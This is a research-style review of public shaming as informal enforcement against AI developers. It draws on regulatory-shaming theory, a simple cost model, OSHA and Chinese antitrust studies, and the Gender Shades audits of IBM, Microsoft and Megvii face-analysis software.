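# Public shaming as informal enforcement against AI developers: cases from China, the EU, the US and the UK

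## What public shaming is and how it can change a developer's conduct

Public shaming of a company means publicly naming it as responsible for bad conduct so that other people's reactions push it to change. It is a kind of informal enforcement because the pressure comes from customers, employees, investors and others who deal with the company, and requires no court order. Governments and campaigners have used it for decades against polluters, employers, drug companies and tax debtors. AI developers have become targets too, often for conduct that no specific rule yet covered.

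Scholars of public shaming in other industries disagree on how far regulators should rely on it. Sharon Yadin, in *Regulatory Shaming* (2019), recommends it to regulators as cheap, legitimate and underused. Judith van Erp, in *Shaming and Compliance*, a 2021 review of the evidence, finds that it improves compliance in several fields but calls it risky because regulators cannot predict or control how an audience will respond.

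### Three channels and the people who react

A press exposé is a journalistic investigation that reveals conduct a firm had not disclosed or had denied. Its influence comes from new evidence, such as leaked documents or test conversations with a chatbot. Journalists have no legal power over the firm, so the exposé's effect depends on who reads it and what they do next.

In official speech, a minister, regulator, prosecutor or legislator criticises a firm or demands a change from it without opening a formal case. American lawyers call the wider practice jawboning. CELE's *Jawboning and lawboning* starts from a definition of it as "compulsion without authority" and raises the question of how an official can compel a company without the authority to do so. Part of the answer is that the official can threaten to obtain the authority. *Ruling by bullying*, a 2026 article on internet governance,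 treats threats of regulation as a form of governance in themselves, which relies on the state's power to regulate while trying to avoid using it.

Much jawboning happens in private, where it is not shaming because no audience can react. An account published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes a US senator's office that wanted to ban a method of targeting political advertisements on Facebook. The office knew the Senate would never pass a ban because so many campaigns relied on the method, so it told Facebook it would press technology firms instead, hoping that one would give way and the others would follow. Facebook kept the method but sharply reduced the targeting options for political advertisers. Companies routinely reject or ignore such requests, according to the same account.

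In official naming, a public body publishes the names of firms that it says have fallen short or have cooperated. A list of firms that cooperated also puts pressure on those left off it, which Yadin calls "soft shaming". Cartwright (2012), in *Publicity, punishment and protection*, distinguishes two functions of adverse publicity, which can punish the firm and can help consumers choose between suppliers. Chinese regulators also use the summons (*yuetan*), which orders a firm's managers to attend a meeting and correct a fault. When the regulator publicises the meeting, the summons becomes a form of official naming backed by legal power.

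According to Yadin, a shamed company's employees may quit, its shareholders may sell, other businesses may refuse contracts, politicians may turn down its donations, and regulators may inspect it more closely. Her *Climate Shaming Corporations* (Duke University, 2022) adds creditors, suppliers, donors and plaintiffs to these audiences. For an AI developer, six groups matter most. The last column below is inferred from what each group stands to lose, and nobody has measured it.

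| Audience | What it can do to a developer | Channel most likely to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Cancel, switch to a rival, sue | A press exposé with examples they recognise from their own use |
| Staff | Quit, protest, leak more documents | A press exposé of something the firm had denied |
| Investors | Sell, withhold new money, press the board | Official speech or naming, as a sign of legal costs to come |
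| App stores | Remove the app, raise its age rating, demand a fix | Official speech aimed at the store as well as the developer |
| Advertisers | Pause spending, end a sponsorship | A press exposé that ties their brand to the harm |
| Legislators | Hold hearings, draft a rule, prompt a regulator | A press exposé, or an official list that shows who refused to cooperate |

Pressure can pass from one group to another. Visa, Adidas and Coca-Cola threatened to stop sponsoring FIFA, football's world governing body, after it was accused of corruption. According to van Erp, they did so because their own stakeholders had pressed them. App stores and advertisers are in a similar position with an AI developer, because they have their own brands to protect and can quickly cut off its distribution or income.

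Investors may be less useful than the table suggests. Van Erp cites several studies which found that share prices fell after accounting fraud but not after environmental offences, human rights violations or other unethical conduct. Shareholders in these studies punished offences that cost them money. Many AI harms fall on third parties, such as a person whose photograph somebody else has altered, and this evidence suggests that investors are unlikely to punish developers for those harms.

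### Yadin's theory of regulatory shaming

Yadin defines regulatory shaming as an administrative agency publishing negative information about a private body, or ordering its publication, in a way that conveys condemnation to the public and serves a regulatory goal. The condemnation distinguishes shaming from ordinary disclosure. A label that gives the grams of trans fat in a snack is ordinary disclosure, because buyers judge the figure for themselves. An agency would be shaming manufacturers if it ranked them by trans fat and added that the worst of them had little regard for their customers' health. Yadin's theory covers only agencies, though she notes that legislators, judges and the media also shame companies.

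The conduct need not be illegal. One of her examples is the US rule that makes public companies publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's, although no law caps that ratio. The example does not quite fit her own definition, since publishing a ratio does not in itself condemn anyone. She grants that regulators often mix the two aims and that the aims can be hard to tell apart.

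Yadin argues that shaming works only if the agency's message reaches the right audience, the audience agrees with it, and the audience then does something that hurts the company. Van Erp describes a similar chain (naming, blaming, shaming, compliance) and collects evidence of where it fails. Newspapers often ignore press releases about small penalties. Some companies are "unshamable" because the public has barely heard of them, and tobacco and gambling firms do well despite already having bad reputations. Audiences may even approve of the misconduct. One study found that misconduct by Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who took it as a sign of boldness. An AI developer that sells its model only to other businesses resembles the little-known companies, and one that advertises fewer restrictions than its rivals may gain users from a scandal over missing restrictions.

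Yadin's first argument for the legitimacy of shaming is its low cost. A press release is nearly free, whereas a fine requires an investigation, hearings and often an appeal. Shaming also fills a gap in what regulatory scholars call the enforcement pyramid, which ranks sanctions from persuasion at the base to loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts at the base and escalates only if the firm does not respond. Without intermediate sanctions, its threats lack credibility because everyone knows it will hesitate to use the extreme ones. Yadin thinks shaming is most useful where a regulator has no formal power yet, and her examples are novelties of the 2010s such as Bitcoin and crowdfunding. If the industry responds to shaming, a law may prove unnecessary, and if it does not, a law becomes easier to justify. Wu (2011) takes a compatible view in *Agency Threats*, arguing that informal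 threats are best justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and are much harder to justify in a settled industry. Yadin adds that starting with mild sanctions and escalating does not suit possible catastrophes, which limits the argument for the more extreme worries about AI.

Yadin also argues on democratic grounds that the agency only supplies information and a judgement, and workers or consumers then decide whether the conduct deserves punishment. Her liberal argument is that the usual objection to shaming, that it degrades a human being, is much weaker when the target is a corporation, which has a reputation but no feelings. She concedes that executives and employees can still suffer, especially where the public identifies a company with its founder. The democratic argument seems the weaker of the two, because the people who respond to a scandal are whoever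 happened to notice it, and public law does not require them to respond proportionately.

The most serious objection concerns due process. A press release damages a company at once, usually without the notice of the charge, chance to answer and right of appeal that come with a fine. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, Nathan Cortez found that most US agencies had not followed a 1973 recommendation to publish standards for such announcements, though a few had, notably the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. Courts rarely reviewed the announcements because they did not regard them as final agency actions. Share prices could drop sharply on news of a preliminary investigation that had found no wrongdoing. Cortez wants agencies to publish standards and courts to review publicity for abuse of discretion. He also wants Congress to strengthen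 agencies' formal powers where necessary, so that they don't have to rely on publicity.

The same objection defeated a plan by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to announce more of its investigations at an early stage. According to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025), the FCA told a House of Lords committee that its investigations took three to four years on average and that 56 per cent ended in no further action. The committee warned that, on that record, about half of the firms would suffer for nothing. In March 2025 the FCA dropped the proposal and kept its old test, under which it announces investigations into regulated firms only in exceptional circumstances. It kept a plan to issue public notices about potentially unlawful activity by firms outside its regulated sector, where its ordinary tools are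 weaker.

Yadin responds to such objections by setting conditions for agencies, which should publish accurately and fairly, act systematically and within the law, and never shame in retaliation. The strength of the due-process objection also depends on what the accuser alleges. If a regulator says that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to a certain question, anyone with access can test the claim by asking the question again. An allegation about what managers knew, and when, cannot be tested this way, so the lack of a hearing could harm the firm much more.

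### What "before any binding rule" can mean

A binding rule is a legal duty that is in force, covers the specific AI conduct, and is enforceable with penalties. The absence of such a rule can mean three different things.

There may be no applicable law. In a country where no statute requires developers to publish their safety tests, a developer that withholds them risks only the reactions of its audiences and the chance that legislators will write such a statute.

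More often there is a general law with no AI-specific duty. Consumer protection, privacy, child protection and product liability law all predate chatbots, but a prosecutor may argue that they apply, so the legal threat is real but uncertain. The effect of publicity is hardest to isolate in this situation, because the same exposé alarms users and alerts prosecutors. Van Erp reports a similar difficulty in Brazil, where the government blacklisted districts with high deforestation and clearing fell by an estimated 13 to 36 per cent. Landowners in those districts also faced more paperwork to get clearing licences, and international NGOs sent help, so shame may have contributed little to the fall.

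Finally, legislators may have adopted an AI rule that is not yet enforceable, so the firm knows what it will have to do and by what date. Publicity can lead the firm to comply sooner, but it is not the cause of compliance that would have happened anyway.

How much officials rely on informal pressure rather than law varies by country. *Jawboning and lawboning* argues that informal pressure over online speech is mainly an American problem, because the US government has unusually little power to pass binding rules on speech but unusually strong economic and political leverage. European states have more legal authority over speech, so their officials can more often back their statements with law. The argument is about speech platforms and applies to AI developers only to the extent that their products raise similar legal questions.

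### A simple cost model

Suppose a firm has made a change under pressure, such as adding human reviewers or switching off a popular feature. Each month it can keep the change or quietly undo it. Let C be the monthly cost of the change, including lost revenue. Let R be the reputational loss the firm expects that month if it goes without the change, and L the expected legal cost of going without it, meaning the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. The firm keeps the change as long as

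R + L > C.

The cost of the change (C) often stays constant, while the reputational loss (R) shrinks as attention moves elsewhere. In the following example, with invented numbers, the change costs 4 million a month, and the reputational loss starts at 10 million and halves every month.

| Month | R alone (millions) | R plus a legal threat of 3 (millions) | C (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
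| 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 3.625 | 4 |

With publicity alone, the firm reverts in month three, when the pressure from publicity has fallen to 2.5 million, below the 4 million cost. Adding a steady legal threat worth 3 million a month delays the reversal to month five. A threat worth more than 4 million a month prevents it, because the legal threat alone then exceeds the cost, however much attention fades.

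A bigger scandal delays the point at which the firm reverts only slightly. If the loss starts at 20 million instead of 10, the firm reverts in month four, one month later. For publicity alone to keep the firm from reverting until month five, the loss would have to start at just over 32 million. A modest legal threat has the same effect as more than tripling the initial loss, because the threat does not fade.

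Repeated checking can deter a firm from reversing a change even without a legal threat. Suppose a journalist might retest the product in any given month, and exposure of a reversal would cost the firm another 10 million. If the chance of a retest is above 40 per cent a month, the expected loss exceeds 4 million and the firm keeps the change.

A repair that the firm pays for only once can outlast the public pressure that prompted it. Suppose the fault is a flaw in the training data, and correcting it costs 12 million. The monthly losses in the example (10, 5, 2.5 and so on) add up to 20 million, so the repair is worth making. Once the firm has paid, undoing the repair saves nothing, so it stays even when R has fallen to zero. A change with a recurring cost, by contrast, gives the firm a reason to reconsider every month. But a developer that replaces its model may have to pay for the one-off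 repair again, at a time when few people remember the original complaint.

Now suppose the firm knows that from month six a law will make it too expensive to go without the change. If it reverts in months three to five, it saves 12 million in costs and suffers about 4.4 million in reputational loss, a net gain of roughly 7.6 million. It will keep the change during those months only if switching it off and on again would cost more than this gain.

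Evidence from outside AI is broadly consistent with the model but does not test it directly. Van Erp describes an experiment in three US states in which researchers wrote to people with tax debts and told some of them that their neighbours would learn of the debt unless they paid. The threat raised payment among people who owed up to $2,500 but not among those who owed more, as expected if people weigh shame against the money needed to avoid it. People with larger debts may also have been unable to pay. R's fading has a parallel in the US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factory pollution. Emissions halved within ten years of its start, amid heavy press coverage, and the effect levelled off once the volume of data grew and attention dropped. The fading took years, so the monthly halving in the example is not an estimate of real speeds.

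The threat of appearing on Slovenia's list of tax debtors was more effective than the listing itself. Businesses cut their tax debts by 8.5 per cent before the first list appeared in 2013, but 96 per cent of the businesses on that list were also on the next one. In the model, a firm that has not yet been in the news can still avoid the whole loss, while a firm already named has suffered much of it and can recover only part. Some of the 96 per cent must also be due to selection, since the debtors most sensitive to shame had already paid.

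The model leaves out motives other than money. Some managers change course because they come to agree with the criticism, and van Erp treats this moral effect as a second, less researched mechanism alongside deterrence. A change made for that reason could last even after it stopped making financial sense. The model also assumes that the change is genuine, but a gesture may be the cheapest way to reduce R. Van Erp cites research on "symbolic" compliance, in which firms try to improve their image without changing what they do.

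### Tests of durability and targeting

Durability means that a change survives after attention fades and new product versions appear. The most direct evidence is a retest, which repeats the original test after the firm says it has fixed the problem. In the worked example, the firm passes any retest in the first two months and fails in the third, so a good result a week after the scandal proves little. Later versions are a harder test, because a developer may have patched one model without preventing the fault from returning in its successor. If a binding duty took effect in month four and the change was still in place a year later, the duty may well be why it lasted, and publicity should be credited only with the first few months.

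Targeting means that the change reaches the firms and the harm at issue without affecting unrelated uses. Publicity often falls on the wrong firm, or on only one of several responsible firms. Van Erp found the selection of offenders for media coverage unpredictable. A well-known chatbot also makes a better story than an obscure one with the same fault. Spillover, in which firms that were not named also change, can partly correct this. In Matthew Johnson's study of press releases about workplace safety, nearby employers improved too.

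The developer responsible for a harm may also change its product without fixing the harm. It may block the exact questions a newspaper printed but not close variants of them, or add a warning where critics had asked for a limit. A retest with reworded questions would catch unblocked variants that repeating the original questions would miss.

Public shaming can also go too far. Yadin worries about over-deterrence, since an agency cannot call off an angry public, and a scandal that a large company survives may ruin a small one. Van Erp adds that a ruined firm cannot pay for the improvements its critics want. With AI products, shaming may also cost users legitimate features. A developer criticised for sexualised pictures of real people, as xAI was over its chatbot Grok, can refuse those requests or shut down image editing for everybody. Blanket shutdowns need little upkeep, so they may last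 longer than a careful filter that somebody has to maintain if the lost feature earned little money.

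## Measured effects in workplace safety and Chinese antitrust

The best measurements of what public shaming does to companies come from workplace safety in the United States and antitrust enforcement in China. Binding rules already covered the conduct in both fields, so the results measure only what publicity adds to law, not how well it works where no such rule exists.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

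The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for breaking safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). Only about one inspection in a hundred led to a fine that large. OSHA sent the releases, which described the violations, to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the practice "regulation by shaming".

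OSHA publicised the worst offenders, so simply comparing publicised firms with others would mislead. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used a regression discontinuity design, comparing workplaces with fines just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for press releases. A workplace fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000 in most respects, but is much more likely to appear in a press release. The design fails if employers or inspectors can push fines to one side of the cutoff. According to a 2017 draft of the paper, OSHA had announced the cutoff only internally, and fines did not bunch on either side of it.

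Johnson then looked at inspections of other workplaces in the same sector over the next three years. According to the *Online Appendix* to Johnson's paper, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection within 5 km of a site whose fine had just passed the cutoff. Because regional offices often ignored the rule, passing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a release, which is 1.68 fewer violations per inspection using unrounded figures. Comparable workplaces averaged 2.3 violations, so this was a 73 per cent reduction.

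| Distance from the publicised site | Fewer violations per inspection | Average without a release | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | about 36% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | about 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

Each row includes the workplaces in the rows above it, so the effect on the more distant workplaces alone may be weaker than the figures in the table. The 73 per cent figure is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from a fifth of the average to more than the entire average. It is much more certain that publicity improved compliance nearby than by how much. In the 2017 draft, Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance. Among the nearest workplaces in the same sector, he found 47 per cent fewer inspections triggered by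 serious accidents.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before Michaels, doubted the result. In *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, he objected that too many other factors affect safety in an area to credit a press release. The cutoff design largely accounts for these factors, which should be much the same on either side of the cutoff. Johnson also found the effect in pre-2009 data from two regions that had used the $40,000 cutoff since at least 2002, but not at the same penalty level in other regions.

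Foulke also expected any effect to be short-lived. Johnson's appendix splits the 0.40 drop by time since the fine. The drop was 0.42 in the first six months, 0.70 in the next six, 0.37 in the second year and 0.50 in the third. Each figure has a wide margin of error, but the effect shows no sign of fading steadily. OSHA kept issuing releases throughout, so employers had regular reminders that they might be next. The effect of a single scandal with no follow-up might wear off much sooner.

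Foulke also criticised the choice of targets. An employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 fine never appeared in a release, but he suggested it might have a bigger safety problem than those named. Johnson's results do not settle whether he was right, although violations in the most hazardous class did fall at neighbouring workplaces.

The effect depended on local conditions. Small local newspapers were more likely to cover a release, and at distances of 5 to 50 km, violations fell by 1.29 per inspection where the main newspaper served few postcodes, compared with 0.42 where it served many. Unions made a larger difference. Within 10 km, a release cut violations by 1.77 in counties with above-median unionisation and had no measurable effect elsewhere. Johnson concludes that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use the news to support their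 demands. Business partners may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

Johnson found that violations of the standards described in the releases fell by 0.22 per inspection, as did violations of all other standards. He took the similar falls as evidence against another explanation, that managers read the releases as a guide to what inspectors were looking for. In that case, they should mainly have fixed the publicised kinds of violation. In proportion, though, the publicised kinds fell by about 25 per cent and the others by about 15 per cent, so some managers may have been learning about OSHA's priorities, although employers also fixed faults that no release had mentioned.

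The evidence is weaker for the publicised workplace itself. Its later inspections found 1.40 fewer violations, against an average of 2.54. When Johnson excluded inspections triggered by complaints, referrals or accidents, the drop was 0.64 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. He had only a few hundred repeat inspections. The study is therefore mainly evidence of spillover to other workplaces, whereas in most cases of shaming an AI developer the question is whether the named firm changed.

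### The claim that one release equals 210 inspections

Johnson's published abstract says that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. He gave the ingredients to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and these found 30 per cent fewer violations. An earlier study had found that a typical inspection leads to 48 per cent fewer violations when inspectors return to the same workplace. The number of equivalent inspections is then

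311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194.

Rounding does not explain the gap between 194 and 210, and the exact inputs behind 210 remain unclear. With the other two inputs unchanged, 210 would require either a fall of 32.4 per cent or an inspection effect of about 44 per cent. A larger group of neighbours would also raise the result. The appendix lists 390,329 inspections in 1,147 peer groups for the 50 km estimate, and using that average of about 340 per group gives about 213. Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, put the improvement within 50 km at 75 per cent of what inspecting every workplace would achieve, whereas 30 divided by 48 is about 63 per cent.

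Statistical uncertainty matters far more than this discrepancy. Across the 95 per cent range for the effect within 50 km, the same formula gives about 50 to 340 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft gave "at least 40" because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km and assumed that a release had at least twice the effect of an inspection on each workplace. Both figures are in circulation because Van Erp repeats the older one in her review.

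The comparison also favours press releases because it includes a release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected, although news of an inspection may also spread. And OSHA cannot replace inspections with publicity, because it has nothing to publicise until an inspection has led to a large fine.

The policy's effects outlasted the policy itself. The Trump administration ended it in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). *Number of Federal Workplace Safety Inspectors Falls to 45-Year Low*, a report by the advocacy group NELP, describes a drop of more than 50 per cent in enforcement press releases, so OSHA evidently still issued some.

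### Publicity as a threat in Chinese antitrust

OSHA publicised workplaces after fining them, and was not supposed to consider the employer's attitude. China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which enforced the antitrust law's pricing rules at the time, used publicity during investigations to make firms give in. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Public Shaming*, examined ten NDRC investigations from 2011 to 2015, involving 95 companies. She traced who first disclosed each investigation and interviewed officials and lawyers.

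The law let the agency decide whether and when to disclose an investigation. It usually waited until the firms had disclosed it, left the firms unnamed, or announced only the final decision. But it went to the state media during three open investigations, one of two state-owned telecom companies in 2011 and the others of infant formula makers and Shanghai gold retailers in 2013. Zhang found that the agency had met strong resistance in all three. In the telecom case, much of it came from other government departments, and the agency's officials hoped public anger would make it harder for those departments to intervene.

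Publicity in the infant formula case was selective. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, named only Biostime. The next day the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, named five more firms. Neither outlet named three others under investigation. An NDRC official told Zhang that the difference reflected how much the firms had cooperated rather than how serious their conduct was. Biostime had resisted the most, while Meiji had volunteered its evidence.

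| Company | Named by | Fine (share of revenue) | Three-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostime | CCTV, *People's Daily* | 6% | -22% |
| Mead Johnson | *People's Daily* | 4% | -5% |
| Abbott | *People's Daily* | 3% | -2% |
| Dumex (Danone) | *People's Daily* | 3% | -1% |
| Wyeth (Nestlé) | *People's Daily* | 0 | 0% |
| Fonterra | Neither | 3% | 0% |
| Beingmate | Neither | 0 | +11% |
| Meiji | Neither | 0 | 0% |

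The official's explanation fits the extreme cases but not those in between. The newspaper named Wyeth, which cooperated enough to avoid a fine, but not Fonterra, which was fined. Zhang's account of the agency's motives relies heavily on anonymous interviews, although press reports on the telecom case support it.

The last column comes from an event study, which estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the wider market would predict. Zhang first fitted each firm's daily return to the return of a market index over 120 trading days, ending 21 days before the announcement:

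Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here Rᵢₜ is firm i's return on day t and Rₘₜ is the market's. The constant αᵢ is the firm's usual return when the market is flat, βᵢ measures how strongly its shares follow the market, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this equation predicts, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over several days.

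Biostime's abnormal returns were -9 per cent on the last trading day before the broadcast, -1 per cent on the first day after it and -12 per cent on the next, for a total of -22 per cent. Because the 9 per cent drop came before the broadcast, it may reflect a leak or the company's own earlier disclosure that it was under investigation. But the shares lost another 19 per cent on the day after this three-day period, and the seven-day total was -37 per cent. The three-day loss was about 4.4 billion yuan, 27 times the eventual fine of 163 million yuan.

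The loss combined reputational damage with investors' estimates of the fine, the profits Biostime would lose by cutting prices, and the harm to its standing with the government. Zhang does not try to separate these. When the agency announced the fine in August, the shares had a positive abnormal return of 7 per cent, which Zhang reads as evidence that the market had overreacted in July. That evidence is weak, because the gain disappeared within five trading days.

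Beingmate competed with the named firms and was under the same investigation, but news reports did not name it. Its shares rose abnormally by 7, 5 and 10 per cent on three successive days, probably because investors thought that the agency was investigating only its competitors. They fell once the company admitted its involvement. Being named did little harm to Abbott, Danone or Nestlé, which earned only 5 to 7 per cent of their revenue in China. Mead Johnson, which earned 31 per cent there, lost much more.

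Zhang's evidence on firms' conduct is less systematic than her evidence on share prices. She writes that after the three cases, firms rarely defended themselves vigorously and none challenged the agency in court. Lawyers used the cases to warn their clients. Carmakers under investigation in 2014 cut spare-part prices before any decision. They may have feared the fines as much as the publicity, since uncooperative firms could expect more of both. The agency stopped using the tactic, perhaps because firms had learned to give in, or because the official who favoured it left the antitrust bureau in early 2015.

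Public criticism can also hurt Chinese firms when it does not depend on whether they cooperate. In *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market*, Liebman and Milhaupt used an event study and interviews to examine the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges' criticism of listed companies, and found significant effects on both the companies and their executives. Zhang argues that a firm which expects criticism whatever it does has no reason to stop resisting. The NDRC gave firms a reason by letting them avoid publicity if they yielded. This can also discourage a firm with a good defence from speaking up, and Zhang thinks it helped the agency push through cases on doubtful legal and economic grounds.

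### Which conditions AI developers meet

Van Erp's review helps to explain why the effects varied so much. She argues that shaming works only if an audience condemns the conduct and the offender values that audience's opinion. An Australian study of nursing homes found that bad press mattered to managers when it reached their professional peers, family, neighbours and friends, but that they did not fear a media scandal in itself. Selling to the public also makes a firm more sensitive to shaming. Slovenia's threat to publish tax debts worked best in industries that sell to consumers. A US study of factory pollution found that plants with more newspaper headquarters nearby emitted less, but only in industries making consumer goods.

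Shaming can backfire when it condemns the offender and casts them out. Van Erp calls this stigmatising shaming and distinguishes it from reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act while expressing trust that the offender will improve. Australian taxpayers who felt stigmatised by the tax authority were more likely to report evading tax later, although the study could not establish that feeling stigmatised caused the evasion.

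No comparable study has measured these effects among AI developers, so applying the findings to them requires inference. Developers of consumer chatbots have well-known brands, which makes shaming more likely to work. Because there are few leading developers, news of a scandal at one quickly reaches the rest even without local newspaper coverage, but the total spillover is also limited. Johnson's figure of 210 inspections depends on there being hundreds of neighbouring workplaces. If only five rivals improved by 30 per cent, his formula would equate the publicity to about three inspections. In a small market, customers who leave the named firm may also go straight to a rival with the same fault, much as investors briefly favoured Beingmate. The many small companies that build apps on other firms' models are more like the workplaces Johnson studied.

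A developer with users worldwide has more people to offend, but they disagree about what is offensive, and anger in one country may threaten only a small part of its revenue. Shareholders of Abbott, a US company, hardly reacted to an accusation in China. Public naming by a government should therefore have more effect in a developer's main markets, or where the government can also block the product.

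The share-price pressure that Zhang measured has less effect on some AI developers because of how they are owned. A privately held developer has no daily share price, although bad publicity can still make its next fundraising harder. Founder control can also protect a listed company's management. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who dislike a decision can sell but cannot outvote him. Pressure from employees may matter more. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but their skills are scarce and rivals want to hire them, which gives them some of the bargaining power that made press releases effective in unionised areas. However, they have less motive to use it than workers near an unsafe factory, who were worried about their own injuries, because the harm from a chatbot usually falls on somebody else.

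The biggest difference between workplace safety and AI may be how faults are detected. OSHA's inspectors could enter a workplace and record its faults before the agency publicised anything. Journalists can question a chatbot, but they usually need a leak to learn that its developer skipped a safety test or ignored the results. Developers that publish detailed test results give critics more material, so shaming may most affect the more open firms.

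## The Gender Shades audit of face analysis systems

Gender Shades is a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and the study named the companies. A follow-up study retested the products after the companies had updated them, and also tested products from two companies not in the first study. Together, the two studies are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among cases of public shaming in AI.

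At the time of the audit, no US law required face analysis software to work equally well for everybody. Buolamwini (2019), in *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, told Massachusetts legislators that face recognition was spreading with "little to no formal oversight". General law still posed some threat. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in December 2018 that some uses of the technology could break laws against discrimination.

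### How the audit worked

Buolamwini became interested in the problem when face detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. Developers could easily miss such faults because the photographs they tested on showed mostly light-skinned people. In two common benchmarks (standard sets of test images), 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their parliamentarians were women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of sunburn. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped the three lighter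 types and the three darker types, then divided each group by gender. This gave four subgroups: darker women (21.3 per cent of the benchmark), darker men (25.0), lighter women (23.3) and lighter men (30.3).

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through each company's product and compared its answer, "male" or "female", with their own label. The error rate for a subgroup S was

err(S) = wrong answers in S ÷ all answers in S.

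Portraits in which the software found no face do not count, so the measure misses the very failure that led Buolamwini to the subject.

Overall, the products classified gender correctly 88 to 94 per cent of the time, but their accuracy differed greatly between subgroups. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were at most 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women they were 20.8 per cent at Microsoft, 34.5 per cent at Megvii and 34.7 per cent at IBM, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, whose portraits matched the European ones in resolution and covered a wide range of skin types. There, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

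The researchers borrowed their disclosure procedure from computer security, where people who discover a flaw usually tell the manufacturer before telling the public. They sent the paper to all three firms on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the firms. The firms therefore had 52 days to prepare, and perhaps longer, since Buolamwini (2017) had already named them in a master's thesis, also called *Gender Shades*, submitted in August 2017.

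### The follow-up and the companies' replies

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018. It added Amazon, which was under criticism for promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first study. All figures in the table are error rates in per cent.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Change (percentage points) | All faces, August 2018 |
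|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | -17.7 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | -19.3 | 0.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | -30.4 | 1.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37 | Unknown | 8.66 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50 | Unknown | 6.60 |

The "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" that Raji and Buolamwini report is in percentage points, as subtracting the columns of error rates confirms. In relative terms, the error rate for darker women fell by 51 per cent at IBM, 88 per cent at Megvii and 93 per cent at Microsoft. The benchmark contains about 271 darker women. IBM's product misclassified about 94 of them at first and 46 later, while Amazon's misclassified 85. These differences are much larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size.

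IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the *New York Times* article. Microsoft released its new version 189 days after the notice, and Megvii took 190 days.

Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation, saying in June 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data, begun collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It claimed to have cut errors on people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. By the follow-up's figures, errors on darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14, broadly consistent with that claim. However, Microsoft may not be a typical target, because Gebru had joined its research division by the time the study appeared.

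IBM's claim was less reliable. The company reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker women in its own version of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Leaving out uncertain answers lowers the measured error rate, particularly for darker women, on whom the original audit had found the software least confident. A customer could apply the same threshold, but would then get no usable answer for some of the people the software had most trouble with.

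Megvii made the largest improvement in percentage points but seems to have made the least effort to publicise it. Its developer platform, Face++, announced a newer version of the face detection service in a notice that did not mention bias. Corbett and Vanian (2018) noted in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* that Megvii had not commented publicly on the study. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language sources, so they may have missed statements in Chinese.

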